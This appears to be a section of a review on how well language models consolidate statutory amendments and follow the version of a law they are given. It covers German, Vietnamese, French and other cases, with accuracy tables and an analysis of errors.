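Every system so far depends on somebody having consolidated the law correctly. Official sites can be slow to add amendments. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) mentions a German data protection act whose May 2024 changes were still missing from the government's online text at the end of July 2025. Courts sometimes apply outdated law too. In 2019, a German court barred evening matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium under noise limits that a more generous rule had replaced two years earlier.

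One study tested whether language models could consolidate amendments into the text of a law. GPT-4.1 extracted the amending instructions from 140 issues of the federal gazette, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied each one to the old text of the provision it amended. The study then compared the 908 results with the government's online text.

| Code | Provisions | Exact matches | Average similarity in meaning |
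|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9% | 97.7% |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3% | 95.6% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8% | 97.7% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2% | 99.0% |
| All | 908 | 50.3% | 97.8% |

Across the measures, the results were 93% to 99% similar to the official text, but only about half matched it exactly. The Income Tax Act had the highest similarity and the fewest exact matches. Its provisions are long, so a wrong word probably has little effect on the average.

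Errors accumulate when several amendments follow one another, because a later instruction may refer to words that an earlier one should have inserted. In a test of 117 such chains, with an average of 2.8 amendments each, only 20.5% of the final texts matched exactly. If every step had an independent 50.3% chance of being right, the figure would be about 15% (0.503^2.8). Similarity in meaning fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%, so a developer who monitored only that score would hardly notice the problem.

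A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact results and found that 27 had no real effect on meaning and 24 had a limited or technical effect. Another 36 changed the substance of the section, and 12 made a major change, a category that includes swapping "may" for "must". If the sample was typical, nearly a quarter of all the single-step results had a substantive error.

The model did not cause all of these errors. The gazette's multi-column PDF files were hard to read automatically, and the researchers suspect that the answer key they had to build contains mistakes. They also left out five gazette issues with backdated amendments, because the government's site does not correct its earlier versions. A stronger model would probably do better than GPT-4.1-mini, but the quality of the source would still matter. Older programs with hand-written rules reached 99.5% accuracy on well-structured Japanese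 statutes but only 37% on Greek PDFs, or 59% with manual corrections. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) reports that a rule-based tool could carry out 93% of the operations that editors had done by hand.

The alternative is to give the model the old provision and the amendment separately, which requires the search to find both. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the example of an application that needed one set of documents under a 2014 circular. A 2018 circular raised this to two sets plus an electronic copy. The paper's improved search recovered the missing amendment in four out of five runs. In the fifth, a model that faithfully followed the 2014 text would have told the applicant to prepare too few documents.

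### How one wrong word defeats a faithful model

Suppose an automatic consolidation of section 574b misses the instruction to replace "in writing" with "in text form". If the section has 100 words, about 98% of the text would still be correct. But a model that follows this text perfectly will give the tenant the wrong answer that the email of February 2025 is invalid. Using prompts, decoding rules or fine-tuning to make the model more faithful to the supplied text would make this error more likely.

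Such an error can also spoil an experiment. The wrong answer matches the old law, so the experimenter would count it as memory override even though the model followed the prompt. Anyone building a test should therefore check the amended words in the prompt against the gazette rather than rely on a similarity score.

### What a date filter leaves open

Even a perfect archive doesn't show which date matters legally. *NitiBench+* filters by the date of the court's decision, although a court may have to apply an earlier version to earlier facts. In some of its cases, the cited law had already been repealed when the court ruled, so this filter could exclude the text the court used. German criminal courts must compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient one, so a filter that accepts only one date would omit one of the two versions they need.

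Retrieval also doesn't ensure that the model follows the text it receives. Even with the German date filter, Prior and colleagues found that many answers fell short of full marks for using the right version, though some of these may be explained by sections that retrieval missed. The French models almost always gave the figure in the supplied version, but those questions asked for obscure amounts that the models had failed to recall. Copying a number that a model has probably not memorized well is much easier than applying an amended rule whose old wording it has memorized.
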